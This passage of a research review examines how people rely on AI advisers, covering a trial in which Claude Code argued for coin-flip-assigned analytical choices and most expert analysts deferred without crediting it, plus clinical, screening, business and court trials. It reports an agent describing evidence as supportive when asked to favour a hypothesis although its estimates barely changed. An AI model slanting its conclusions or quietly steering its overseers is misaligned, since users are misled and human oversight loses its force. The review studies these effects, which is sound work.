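In an invented example, an assistant is right 95 per cent of the time when it drafts letters and 60 per cent of the time when it answers questions about dosage. A manager who has mostly used it for letters believes it is right 90 per cent of the time on both. If she uses it 100 times for each task and checks nothing, she will expect 10 errors in each, but 5 bad letters and 40 wrong answers about dosage will get through.

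Making her more cautious in general would not solve this. If she believed the assistant's average accuracy of 77.5 per cent applied to both tasks, she would correctly expect 45 errors in total, but she would still have no reason to think a dose more likely to be wrong than a letter.

This matters when she decides what to check. Suppose she has time to check 100 of the 200 answers and finds every error in the ones she checks. If she divides her time equally, she will find about 22 errors and miss about 23. If she checks only the doses, she will find 40 and miss 5, all of them in letters. She might check the doses first anyway because a wrong dose is more dangerous, but a difference in danger wouldn't help her choose between two tasks whose errors are equally serious.

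### Making trust specific to the task

The most direct remedy is to measure the assistant's error rate on each task. This can take little work when a belief about its accuracy is badly wrong. If a doctor checks ten of the dosage answers, she will find about four errors on average. If the assistant were 90 per cent accurate, she would find four or more only about 1 per cent of the time. But ten letters would not be enough to tell 95 per cent accuracy from 90, and telling 99 per cent from 97 would take hundreds. The clinic would also have to decide what counts as one task, since an assistant could be good at adults' doses and bad at children's.

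There is less evidence that people adjust their trust when they see such figures. Longoni and colleagues told some participants that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations were inaccurate, but those participants still expected more mistakes from the second algorithm than from the second person. That rate covered the whole programme, however, and a figure for the particular system might have had more effect.

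The assistant could instead state how sure it is of each answer. This would help the manager if its confidence dropped from about 95 per cent on letters to about 60 per cent on doses. If it claimed to be 90 per cent sure of both, it would reinforce her mistake. The evidence so far is discouraging, because showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average in Vaccaro and colleagues' review.

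Feedback has somewhat better support. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with 60 choices, most participants ended with the best policy, especially when the AI seemed less human. But everyone got feedback, so we can't tell how much it helped. The labels on the problems may also have helped, because participants could keep a separate record of the AI's accuracy on each type, which a manager who remembers only that the assistant is "usually right" doesn't have.

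General training in how to use AI may not be a good substitute. Consultants given GPT-4 and this training did worse on the brand case than those given GPT-4 without it, although the difference was only marginally significant.

Feedback also stops when people stop using the assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned only how the human or AI they had chosen performed, and the manager is in the same position. If she stops asking about dosage after the assistant gets a few doses wrong, she won't find out when a new version gets better at it. The clinic could detect both improvements and declines by rerunning a set of dosage questions with known answers after every update.

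## Experiments with professionals on realistic cases

Professionals often make judgement calls where the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. For example, a doctor checking her clinic's antibiotic protocol can look up whether a dose is correct, but whether to treat mild infections at once or ask patients to wait two days may depend on how she weighs quick relief against the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. An AI adviser can influence such a call without making a mistake, so an experiment that only scores answers as right or wrong will miss the influence.

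### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), a trial that measures this influence. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. The analysts received data about an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether the programme made farms more productive, and recommend whether to roll it out to all members or discontinue it. Each worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

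The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), a data scientist's commentary on the trial, lists the options. The last column gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent, as reported in *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article from the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Took the agent's side |
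|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

Levels adjustment compares the farms' productivity after allowing for other differences between them, while difference-in-differences compares how much each group of farms changed over time.

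These choices can change the conclusion. Suppose the advice raises enrolled farms' yield per hectare by 5 per cent and their operating costs by 4 per cent. Their yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1 per cent. If half of the members enrolled and the others gained nothing, the average rise in yield per hectare across all members is 2.5 per cent. According to Obozrevatel, the cooperative wanted an improvement of 3 to 4 per cent. The programme would therefore meet the target on enrolled farms' yield per hectare but miss it on the other two measures, even with no error in the data or the code.

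For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for its side, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it. Nobody told the analysts that the agent's preferences were assigned.

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts sided with the agent 86 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because they would have sided with it about 50 per cent of the time if it had no influence. The main estimate allows for this by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. If 72 of 100 analysts followed the agent and the other 28 chose the same option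 whatever it favoured, the coin flip would put the agent on the side of about 14 of the 28, so 86 would agree with it.

### Relying too much when no answer is correct

Neither option was wrong in any of these decisions, so the analysts could not overrely on the agent in the usual sense. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on reliance usually assumes a correct answer, which researchers use to judge whether a person trusted advice too much or too little. The choice between two reasonable measures of a farm's productivity has no correct answer. The trial therefore measures deference, meaning how far the agent's preference determined the choice, and not whether the choice was good.

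*Studio Anthropic*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual autonomy. This is a fair point about any single analyst. An analyst who hears a good case for yield per hectare, finds nothing wrong with it and adopts it has behaved reasonably. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would have heard a good case for yield per unit of cost and would probably have adopted that. Because she hears an advocate for only one side, chance decides what she measures, even though each step of her reasoning may be sound.

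Deferring to the agent matters more when analysts already have a preference, and some of them did. Among analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view, 60 per cent switched if it disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent if it agreed. Some may have had only a weak first preference, and changing one's mind after a good argument is part of an analyst's job. The trial doesn't show which analysts were persuaded and which went along to save effort.

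This deference is not a problem if the cooperative wants only a competent calculation, since either option will do. But if it is paying for the analyst's experience of which measures mislead farmers, it gets less of that experience than it thinks.

### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that 54 per cent of analysts in the trial recommended a rollout when the agent favoured one, compared with 36 per cent when it didn't. The main statistical model estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference had no effect, a result at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. TecnoAndroid reports that the test was one-tailed, meaning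 it counted only effects in the predicted direction. If so, a standard two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is weaker evidence of a direct effect.

The researchers' explanation is that analysts had less to judge at this stage because they could compare an estimate with a threshold. But the agent had already helped to shape the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation using only the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions. They were right for 82 per cent of the analysts who recommended either a rollout or an end to the programme, compared with 61 per cent if they had always guessed the more common recommendation.

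Most of the agent's influence on the recommendation seems to have come through earlier technical choices, where a manager reading the report would be unlikely to look for it. The 82 per cent figure needs confirmation because the researchers did not register this analysis in advance and the sample was small.

The researchers did register a test of whether the agent could get analysts to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate. The agent's preference raised the share who did so by 23 percentage points, but this may be due to chance (p = 0.11).

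### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When the researchers asked them to justify those decisions, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

The analysts were not necessarily hiding the agent's role. They had to say why an option was reasonable, and a person who has accepted an argument will naturally give it as her reason, wherever she first heard it. Her justification shows that she can defend her choice, but a reviewer may wrongly take it as evidence that she would have made the same choice without the agent.

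Fifty-two per cent of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been partly right, because many of them probably took the last step themselves, comparing their estimate with the threshold. But according to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced these analysts about as much as it influenced those who gave it more of the credit. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident as the rest, so confidence was no better as a guide to its influence. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. He suggests instructing the agent to state each choice it makes and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

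### How far the result applies

The trial covered one task in one profession with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect. An ordinary agent may mention both options or have no consistent preference, so 86 per cent is not an estimate of how often analysts defer at work. Nobody in the trial worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so it can't show whether people defer more to an AI than to a persuasive co-worker.

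Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the three researchers work there, and the third was in its fellowship programme. The main finding is not good publicity for the company, because it suggests that people who supervise Claude may not be much of a check on it. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the trial, presents the result as a question about human oversight. Still, a company chooses which studies of its products to run and publish, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the trial.

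Claude Code looks better in a comparison with analysts who didn't use AI, but this comparison is much less reliable. Eleven other analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with Claude Code, and Mediafax reports that six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. Because the 11 chose their own group and had less experience on average, the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the AI. If some of it did, a ban on agents might protect the analysts' independence but lead to more mistakes.

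The researchers also worry about many teams using models with the same preferences. Suppose five teams each face a decision on which unaided analysts split evenly between two options. If the teams decide independently, the chance that all five choose the same option is about 6 per cent. If every team has an agent that favours the same option, and each team follows its agent 86 per cent of the time, the chance is about 47 per cent. A government that saw five teams using the same method might think it was clearly the best, even though the agreement came from the software.

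This calculation assumes that agents share a preference, but some evidence suggests they may not. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared agents with teams of human analysts, without assigning the agents a preferred method. OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code varied its methods considerably more. Both agents' results were broadly consistent with the human teams' results. If agents have no shared preference, the teams using them would not all favor the same methods, though each analyst's choices could still depend on what her agent proposed.

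The same paper also found that when researchers told Claude Code to select findings that supported a hypothesis, its numerical estimates hardly changed, but it almost always described the evidence as supportive in its written conclusions. A reader who relied on those conclusions would have been misled, but could have noticed the problem by checking the estimates.

### Correcting a wrong mark

The analysts could have followed the agent because of its arguments or because it was an AI. An experiment on marking tests the second possibility on its own. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They randomly labelled the mark as a person's or an AI's, and separately varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The experts then gave a revised mark. Unlike the farm analysis,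 this task had an objective rating, so the researchers could measure how far each revised mark was from the correct one.

When the suggested score was too harsh, the error left after experts adjusted it was 22 per cent larger if the score was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person. Suppose the work deserves 80 and the suggested score is 60. If experts who think a person gave the score raise it to 70, leaving an error of 10, experts who think an AI gave it would raise it to about 68, leaving an error of about 12. When the suggested score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

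A general faith in machines doesn't easily explain this result, because it should have affected responses to lenient scores too. Goulas and colleagues found that experts who saw a harsh score attributed more ability and responsibility to the algorithm, and that these perceptions explain more than half of the effect. Perhaps a severe mark seems rigorous, while a generous one seems like a careless mistake. The role of these perceptions is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the experts' opinions of the algorithm. Finding a clear effect for harsh scores but not for lenient ones also doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

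If the pattern holds, experts will correct an AI's errors unevenly. A school that asks teachers to review automated marks might find the average correction satisfactory, even though students marked too harshly regain fewer of their lost marks than they would if a person had made the same mistake.

### A strategy assistant for managers

The most direct test of whether some professionals handle AI advice better than others comes from business strategy. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, a system of ten specialised AI assistants that guides managers through building and testing a theory of why a business would succeed. The paper reports a December 2024 experiment with a smaller, three-assistant version, in which one assistant directed each request, one generated theories and one explained and coached.

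The researchers recruited 976 managers through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them to plan a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Every manager first wrote a plan alone, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then revised the plan alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with the small version of Aristotle. Both AI systems ran on GPT-4o and appeared under the name "Aristotle", so any difference between them came from the design. Two experts rated every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from.

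The table shows how much more each group's figures rose than those of managers who revised alone. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Managers | AI | Own estimate of success | Quality rated by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (976) | GPT-4o | +1.7 points | +0.26* |
| All (976) | Aristotle | +3.3 points* | −0.03 |
| With a PhD (113) | GPT-4o | +4.7 points* | +0.55 |
| With a PhD (113) | Aristotle | +8.4 points* | +0.16 |
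| At least 10 years as a manager (184) | GPT-4o | +0.8 points | +0.20 |
| At least 10 years as a manager (184) | Aristotle | +4.0 points | +0.42* |

On average, managers who used Aristotle became more optimistic about their plans, but the experts thought the plans were no better. Managers who used plain GPT-4o wrote somewhat better plans. The gap between optimism and quality was widest among Aristotle users with PhDs, while experienced managers who used Aristotle improved their plans.

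One possible reason appears in the managers' messages. Of the people with PhDs who used Aristotle, 64 per cent sent it a single request, compared with 34 per cent of those who used GPT-4o. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas. Someone who asks once and accepts a well-structured reply may gain confidence from its academic language, but this is a guess, because the managers chose how to use the system.

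*Beyond Black Boxes* reports that the experienced managers' confidence rose by 0.385 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.012), more than the average rise. Yet it says that they improved "without confidence inflation", which is defensible only if it means that better plans justified the extra confidence.

The evidence for that improvement is also fragile. Its p-value is 0.046, and the researchers tested eight outcomes for each AI system in each group, so a few such results could occur by chance. The experienced managers' gain with Aristotle was also not clearly larger than their gain with GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately made the test hard for Aristotle by using a cut-down version and a fairly simple problem, so its weak average result may not apply to the full version. Because the company was fictional, no one could check whether the strategies would work, and the experts' ratings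 agreed only modestly with those of two language models that scored the same plans.

### Whether expertise protects people

The studies of analysts and education experts show that expertise wasn't enough to prevent deference. The Boston Consulting Group experiment, in which skilled consultants did worse on a business case with GPT-4, suggests the same. None of the analysts or education experts was a novice, so those two studies can't show whether novices would have deferred more.

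Expertise probably helps most when the adviser makes a mistake that an expert can recognise. A doctor will notice a dose ten times too high. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI. That skill is less useful on a judgement call, because a sound argument for one of two good options contains no mistake to notice. Practitioners of causal inference almost certainly knew that difference-in-differences was available, yet 82 per cent sided with the agent on the method of comparison.

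An expert can recognise that there is a choice to make, which a novice often can't. The clinic manager might read the draft protocol as the only correct procedure, while a doctor could see that waiting two days was an option and ask the assistant to argue for it. The trial with analysts suggests that many experts won't do this unprompted.

The kind of expertise may also matter. In the Aristotle experiment, more years of management experience were associated with better plans and a PhD with greater optimism, although the two groups overlapped to an unknown extent and neither consisted of food waste specialists. An employer who picks reviewers by qualifications may therefore miss the people who question the AI most.

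### Whether the professional or the AI should go first

A common suggestion is to have professionals commit to a view before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues (2025) tested the order in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. A customised version of GPT gave its assessment before the clinician in one arrangement and after the clinician in the other. In both, the AI then wrote a synthesis of where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, with comments on each.

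Clinicians scored 85 per cent on average when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent when they used conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly different from clinicians' scores with the AI in either order. The trial therefore found that the AI improved clinicians' performance, but found no sign that clinicians and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

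This doesn't settle whether order matters, because the AI was so accurate. When an adviser is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 diagnoses. If seeing its answer first leads clinicians to accept four more of its right answers and one more of its wrong ones, they will score three points higher, which is the difference Everett and colleagues observed. A trial would need many cases on which the AI was wrong to show whether deciding first protects clinicians from its mistakes. The synthesis may also have reduced the effect of order, since it made every clinician look at the disagreements.

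In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had taken a side before hearing from the agent were somewhat more independent. They ended up on its side 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and 94 per cent when it agreed. A coin flip decided whether it agreed, so the average should be about 77 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for all decisions. But the researchers didn't choose who would take a side early, and those who did may already have had firmer views. Even if deciding first explains the whole difference, these analysts still ended up on the agent's side in most disagreements.

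## Trials in clinics, businesses and courts

The professionals in those experiments worked on simulated cases, so their decisions had no real consequences. In a field trial, researchers randomly assign an AI adviser to some real decisions, then follow the businesses, patients or defendants affected. These trials have covered four roles for AI: a mentor that answers a business owner's questions, a monitor that checks a clinician's notes, an allocator that decides how many radiologists read an image, and an informant that gives a judge a risk score.

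### A business mentor on WhatsApp

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, including farmers, food sellers and car wash owners. They gave a random half access to a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Owners could ask about any problem in the business and were free to ignore the answers.

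The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenues or profits. But the adviser made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10 per cent worse, and may have made those that had been doing well perform over 15 per cent better. The effects on the two groups differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations. If half of the businesses did 10 per cent worse and half did 15 per cent better, the average gain would be only 2.5 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size.

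The difference seems to come from which advice the owners chose to implement. The researchers found no sign that weaker owners asked worse questions or received worse advice.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A tea seller sells 100 cups a day at 30 shillings each, and each cup costs her 20 to make, so she earns 1,000 shillings. The adviser gives her several ideas, including lowering her price. If she charges 27 shillings, she has to sell 143 cups to earn the same amount. If she knows her street well, she can guess whether she would sell the extra 43 cups. Otherwise, she may choose the price cut because it is easy to carry out, and earn less from an idea that would have worked somewhere else.

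This explanation is tentative because past performance is an imperfect measure of judgement. Owners of stronger businesses may simply have had the money to try the better ideas.

In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, by contrast, weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe project, possibly because it could write much of what they had to hand in, so they could use its work directly. The tea seller gets only a list of ideas, and still has to pick one and make it work.

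### A monitor in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, treat most of the patients. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read their notes during each visit. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, she gets a green tick if the AI finds no problems, a yellow bell that she can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her plan or keep it. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits.

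*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the new version in 15 of the clinics. Penda randomized clinicians rather than visits, with 57 getting the tool and 49 working without it. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error in the main study period.

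| Error in | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

That is one fewer treatment error for about every 14 visits. But the physicians judged the visits only from clinicians' notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, their typical note had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. Physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

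Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others (p = 0.23). Penda got answers from fewer than four in ten patients.

Korom and colleagues stress that clinicians kept control of every decision. At first, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left at least one unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, the same range as in the group that could not see them. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed each of them how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20 per cent, while the other group's stayed at about 40. The tool reduced treatment errors by 13 per cent in this period. The estimated reduction in the first month was 4 per cent, with a confidence interval from a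 3 per cent increase to an 11 per cent reduction. Penda had also made the software faster by then, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

A clinician in this scheme may still reject an alert, but each rejection makes her ranking worse even if she is right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients whose notes explained that they were vomiting everything they swallowed. By ranking clinicians this way, Penda gave the AI some real authority over treatment without changing anyone's formal authority. Clinicians triggered fewer red alerts as the study went on, which could mean that they were making fewer mistakes or had learned what to write to avoid an alert.

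Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a later randomised trial with a more demanding main outcome, treatment failure as judged by experts. They assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent).

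After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with an interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The unadjusted result pointed the other way, probably because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. The busiest clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

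Experts again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they rated a treatment plan appropriate were 71 per cent higher for these clinicians (interval 25 to 134 per cent). But the trial found no clear improvement in how often feverish patients got the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure started treatment, so the better notes are weak evidence that the tool made patients healthier.

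This time Penda offered no incentives to follow the alerts. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified only 28 per cent of the time. Clinicians kept real authority over treatment but, if the panel was right, often rejected good advice.

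A monitor can still matter a great deal to an individual patient. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would ordinarily have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist. A monitor could catch many such cases without visibly changing a failure rate that is already about 2 per cent.

### An allocator of radiologists' attention

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. HealthDay (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening and excluded 19 from the analysis.

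ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that early results showed 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers detected. Standard screening takes two readings per woman, or 200 for 100 women. A 44 per cent cut leaves 112, so roughly 12 women in 100 had two readers and the other 88 had one.

Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

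ecancer describes this as a 12 per cent reduction, which is right for the women in the trial but may be partly chance. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. A rough 95 per cent interval from these counts runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to almost 20 per cent more. The researchers had designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new system is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it passed that test.

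The evidence is firmer that AI improved sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. According to epocrates, sensitivity was higher with AI than with standard screening, where it was 73.8 per cent (p = 0.031), while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. But sensitivity also rises when screening finds harmless cancers, so the increase could overstate the benefit to women.

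Radiologists still interpreted every image, but they no longer decided which ones deserved a second opinion. A radiologist who reads alone never finds out what a colleague would have noticed, so she can't easily tell when the AI should have sent the image to a second reader. The two uses of AI may also fail together. If the software overlooks a tumour, it is likely to send the image to only one radiologist and give her no mark to look at. The trial suggests that such failures were too rare to do much harm overall.

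Whoever sets the cut-off score has a lot of control over this system. A lower cut-off sends more women's images to two readers, which takes more of radiologists' time. The person setting it affects thousands of readings without looking at any particular woman's image.

### An informant in a Wisconsin court

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses nine factors, including age but mostly criminal history, to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the risk scores into a recommendation, which the judge can follow, modify or ignore. The PSA is a single-task adviser, and its design is much older than that of a language model.

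Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, randomised cases rather than judges. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only for even-numbered cases. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 948 cases with the PSA and 705 of 943 without it.

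The PSA had some influence on the judge's decisions, even though these totals are nearly equal. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, which staff calculated for every case. The judge agreed with the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time without seeing it and 75.5 per cent of the time when shown it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with an interval of roughly 2 to 10.

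Their counts also show that the PSA changed who had to pay cash bail more than it changed how many did, which is why the totals barely moved. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 52 per cent of cases after seeing the recommendation and in 43 per cent without seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge required cash in 11 per cent of cases after seeing the recommendation and in 15 per cent without seeing it.

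The changes did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, 27.3 per cent of people committed a new crime when the judge had the PSA, compared with 28.0 per cent when the judge did not. A rough interval for that difference runs from 5 percentage points lower with the PSA to 3 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

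They also asked whether the court would do better to follow the PSA automatically. This is hard to answer because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But the judge gave signature bonds to 357 people for whom the PSA recommended cash, and their behaviour shows how often cash would have been unnecessary. The researchers used cases like these to calculate the best and worst that the PSA could have done alone. Even at best, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. It would also have made more errors overall in predicting violent crime.

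The researchers also gave Llama 3, a general-purpose model, the same facts about each person and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. The test was somewhat unfair to both systems, because the judge also had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. But it does show what a court could lose by treating an adviser's summary as the whole case.

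The judge clearly kept real authority here and had enough independent information to use it. The best rule the researchers found, showing the PSA only for people with high risk scores, would reduce errors by just one percentage point. These results are provisional because they cover one county and about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, but they fit the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

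### Comparing the roles

| Role | Assigned at random | What the AI settled | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor (GPT-4 business adviser) | 640 business owners | Nothing, but it supplied ideas | No clear average effect; weaker businesses did worse |
| Monitor (AI Consult, later trial) | 103 clinical officers | When to interrupt | Better notes; no clear change in treatment failure |
| Allocator (MASAI) | 105,934 women | Whether one or two radiologists read an image | 44% less reading; interval cancers not inferior |
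| Informant (PSA) | 1,891 court cases | Nothing | Small shift towards its advice; no gain in accuracy |

The judge and the business owners kept the most authority, and on average the AI did not clearly help them. The allocator took over a whole decision and had the best results. But the court trial is good evidence that AI doesn't always work best when people can't overrule it, because more people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily if the county had made the PSA binding. Taking away a person's discretion helps only if the AI makes that particular decision better than the person does.

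The allocator's job was also easier to do well, because its AI performed one task with images and doctors can eventually check whether a woman had cancer. A radiologist remained in charge of every reading, so the results don't support removing radiologists. MASAI was by far the largest trial, which made small differences in health easier to detect.

Penda's results suggest that an AI adviser's official role matters less than how an employer enforces it. The same monitor was close to an informant when clinicians could dismiss alerts without consequences, and closer to a supervisor when Penda ranked them by the alerts they left unresolved. Enforcement seems to have improved clinicians' notes, but the trial that followed patients did not include it, so nobody knows whether stricter enforcement would have made patients healthier or mainly made clinicians more obedient.

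A general-purpose assistant could take all four roles in one clinic. The manager might ask it how to shorten queues, let it check prescriptions, have it choose which test results need a second doctor, and use its estimates of who will miss an appointment. She would probably notice its influence least when it selects test results for review, because a doctor would still sign every one. She could keep some control by also sending a second doctor a random sample of the results it didn't select, and counting what the first doctor missed.

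### Effects beyond the trials

None of these trials followed people long enough to see how years of advice affect them. Agweyu and colleagues stopped following people after two weeks, and MASAI counted cancers over only about two years. Clinicians could learn from a monitor's corrections or lose the skill to work without it. A business owner might need more than a few months to profit from a good idea, or to discover that she had cut her prices too far.

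Trials can also miss or mismeasure effects on people who never see the advice. Suppose two cafés on the same street each have 100 customers, and only one has the AI adviser. If its owner attracts ten customers from her neighbour, a trial that compares 110 with 90 will show a difference of 20, although the two cafés together have gained no customers. The clinic trial could instead understate the tool's benefit, since one Penda clinician reported that colleagues without AI Consult had started writing better notes too. Fewer unnecessary antibiotics would also help people outside the clinics by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria, but a 14-day count of Penda's patients could not include that benefit.

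The language models in these trials are also out of date. The Kenyan owners used GPT-4 in 2023, and Penda's clinicians used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. A newer model might give weak businesses fewer harmful ideas, or ideas so persuasive that owners examine them less. In the clinics, however, the quality of the advice was probably not the main obstacle, because the panel approved of 92 per cent of the red alerts but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them.

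## Records of use and studies of workplaces

The trials in clinics, businesses and courts tested AI in roles designed in advance. With a general-purpose assistant, people choose for themselves what to ask and how closely to check the answer. AI companies hold records of millions of these exchanges, and researchers have asked workers how they use AI. Both kinds of evidence describe everyday use better than experiments do, but they rarely show whether people's decisions improved.

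### What a usage record contains

A usage record is the text of someone's conversation with an AI system, along with details such as how many actions the system took. Companies can't have staff read hundreds of thousands of private conversations, so a language model reads and categorizes them, and researchers work with the totals.

The record includes only what happened on the screen. Suppose the clinic manager asks her AI assistant which of two glove suppliers to use, reads its advice, and replies "the second one, then". The record contains the advice and her reply, but not her earlier phone calls to both suppliers or the colleague who persuaded her to change her mind that afternoon. If she had closed the window without replying, the record wouldn't show whether she took the advice.

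Users also choose how to work with the AI instead of being randomly assigned a method. If those who write long instructions get better results, the instructions may have helped, or these users may have brought easier problems.

### Who decides in a coding session

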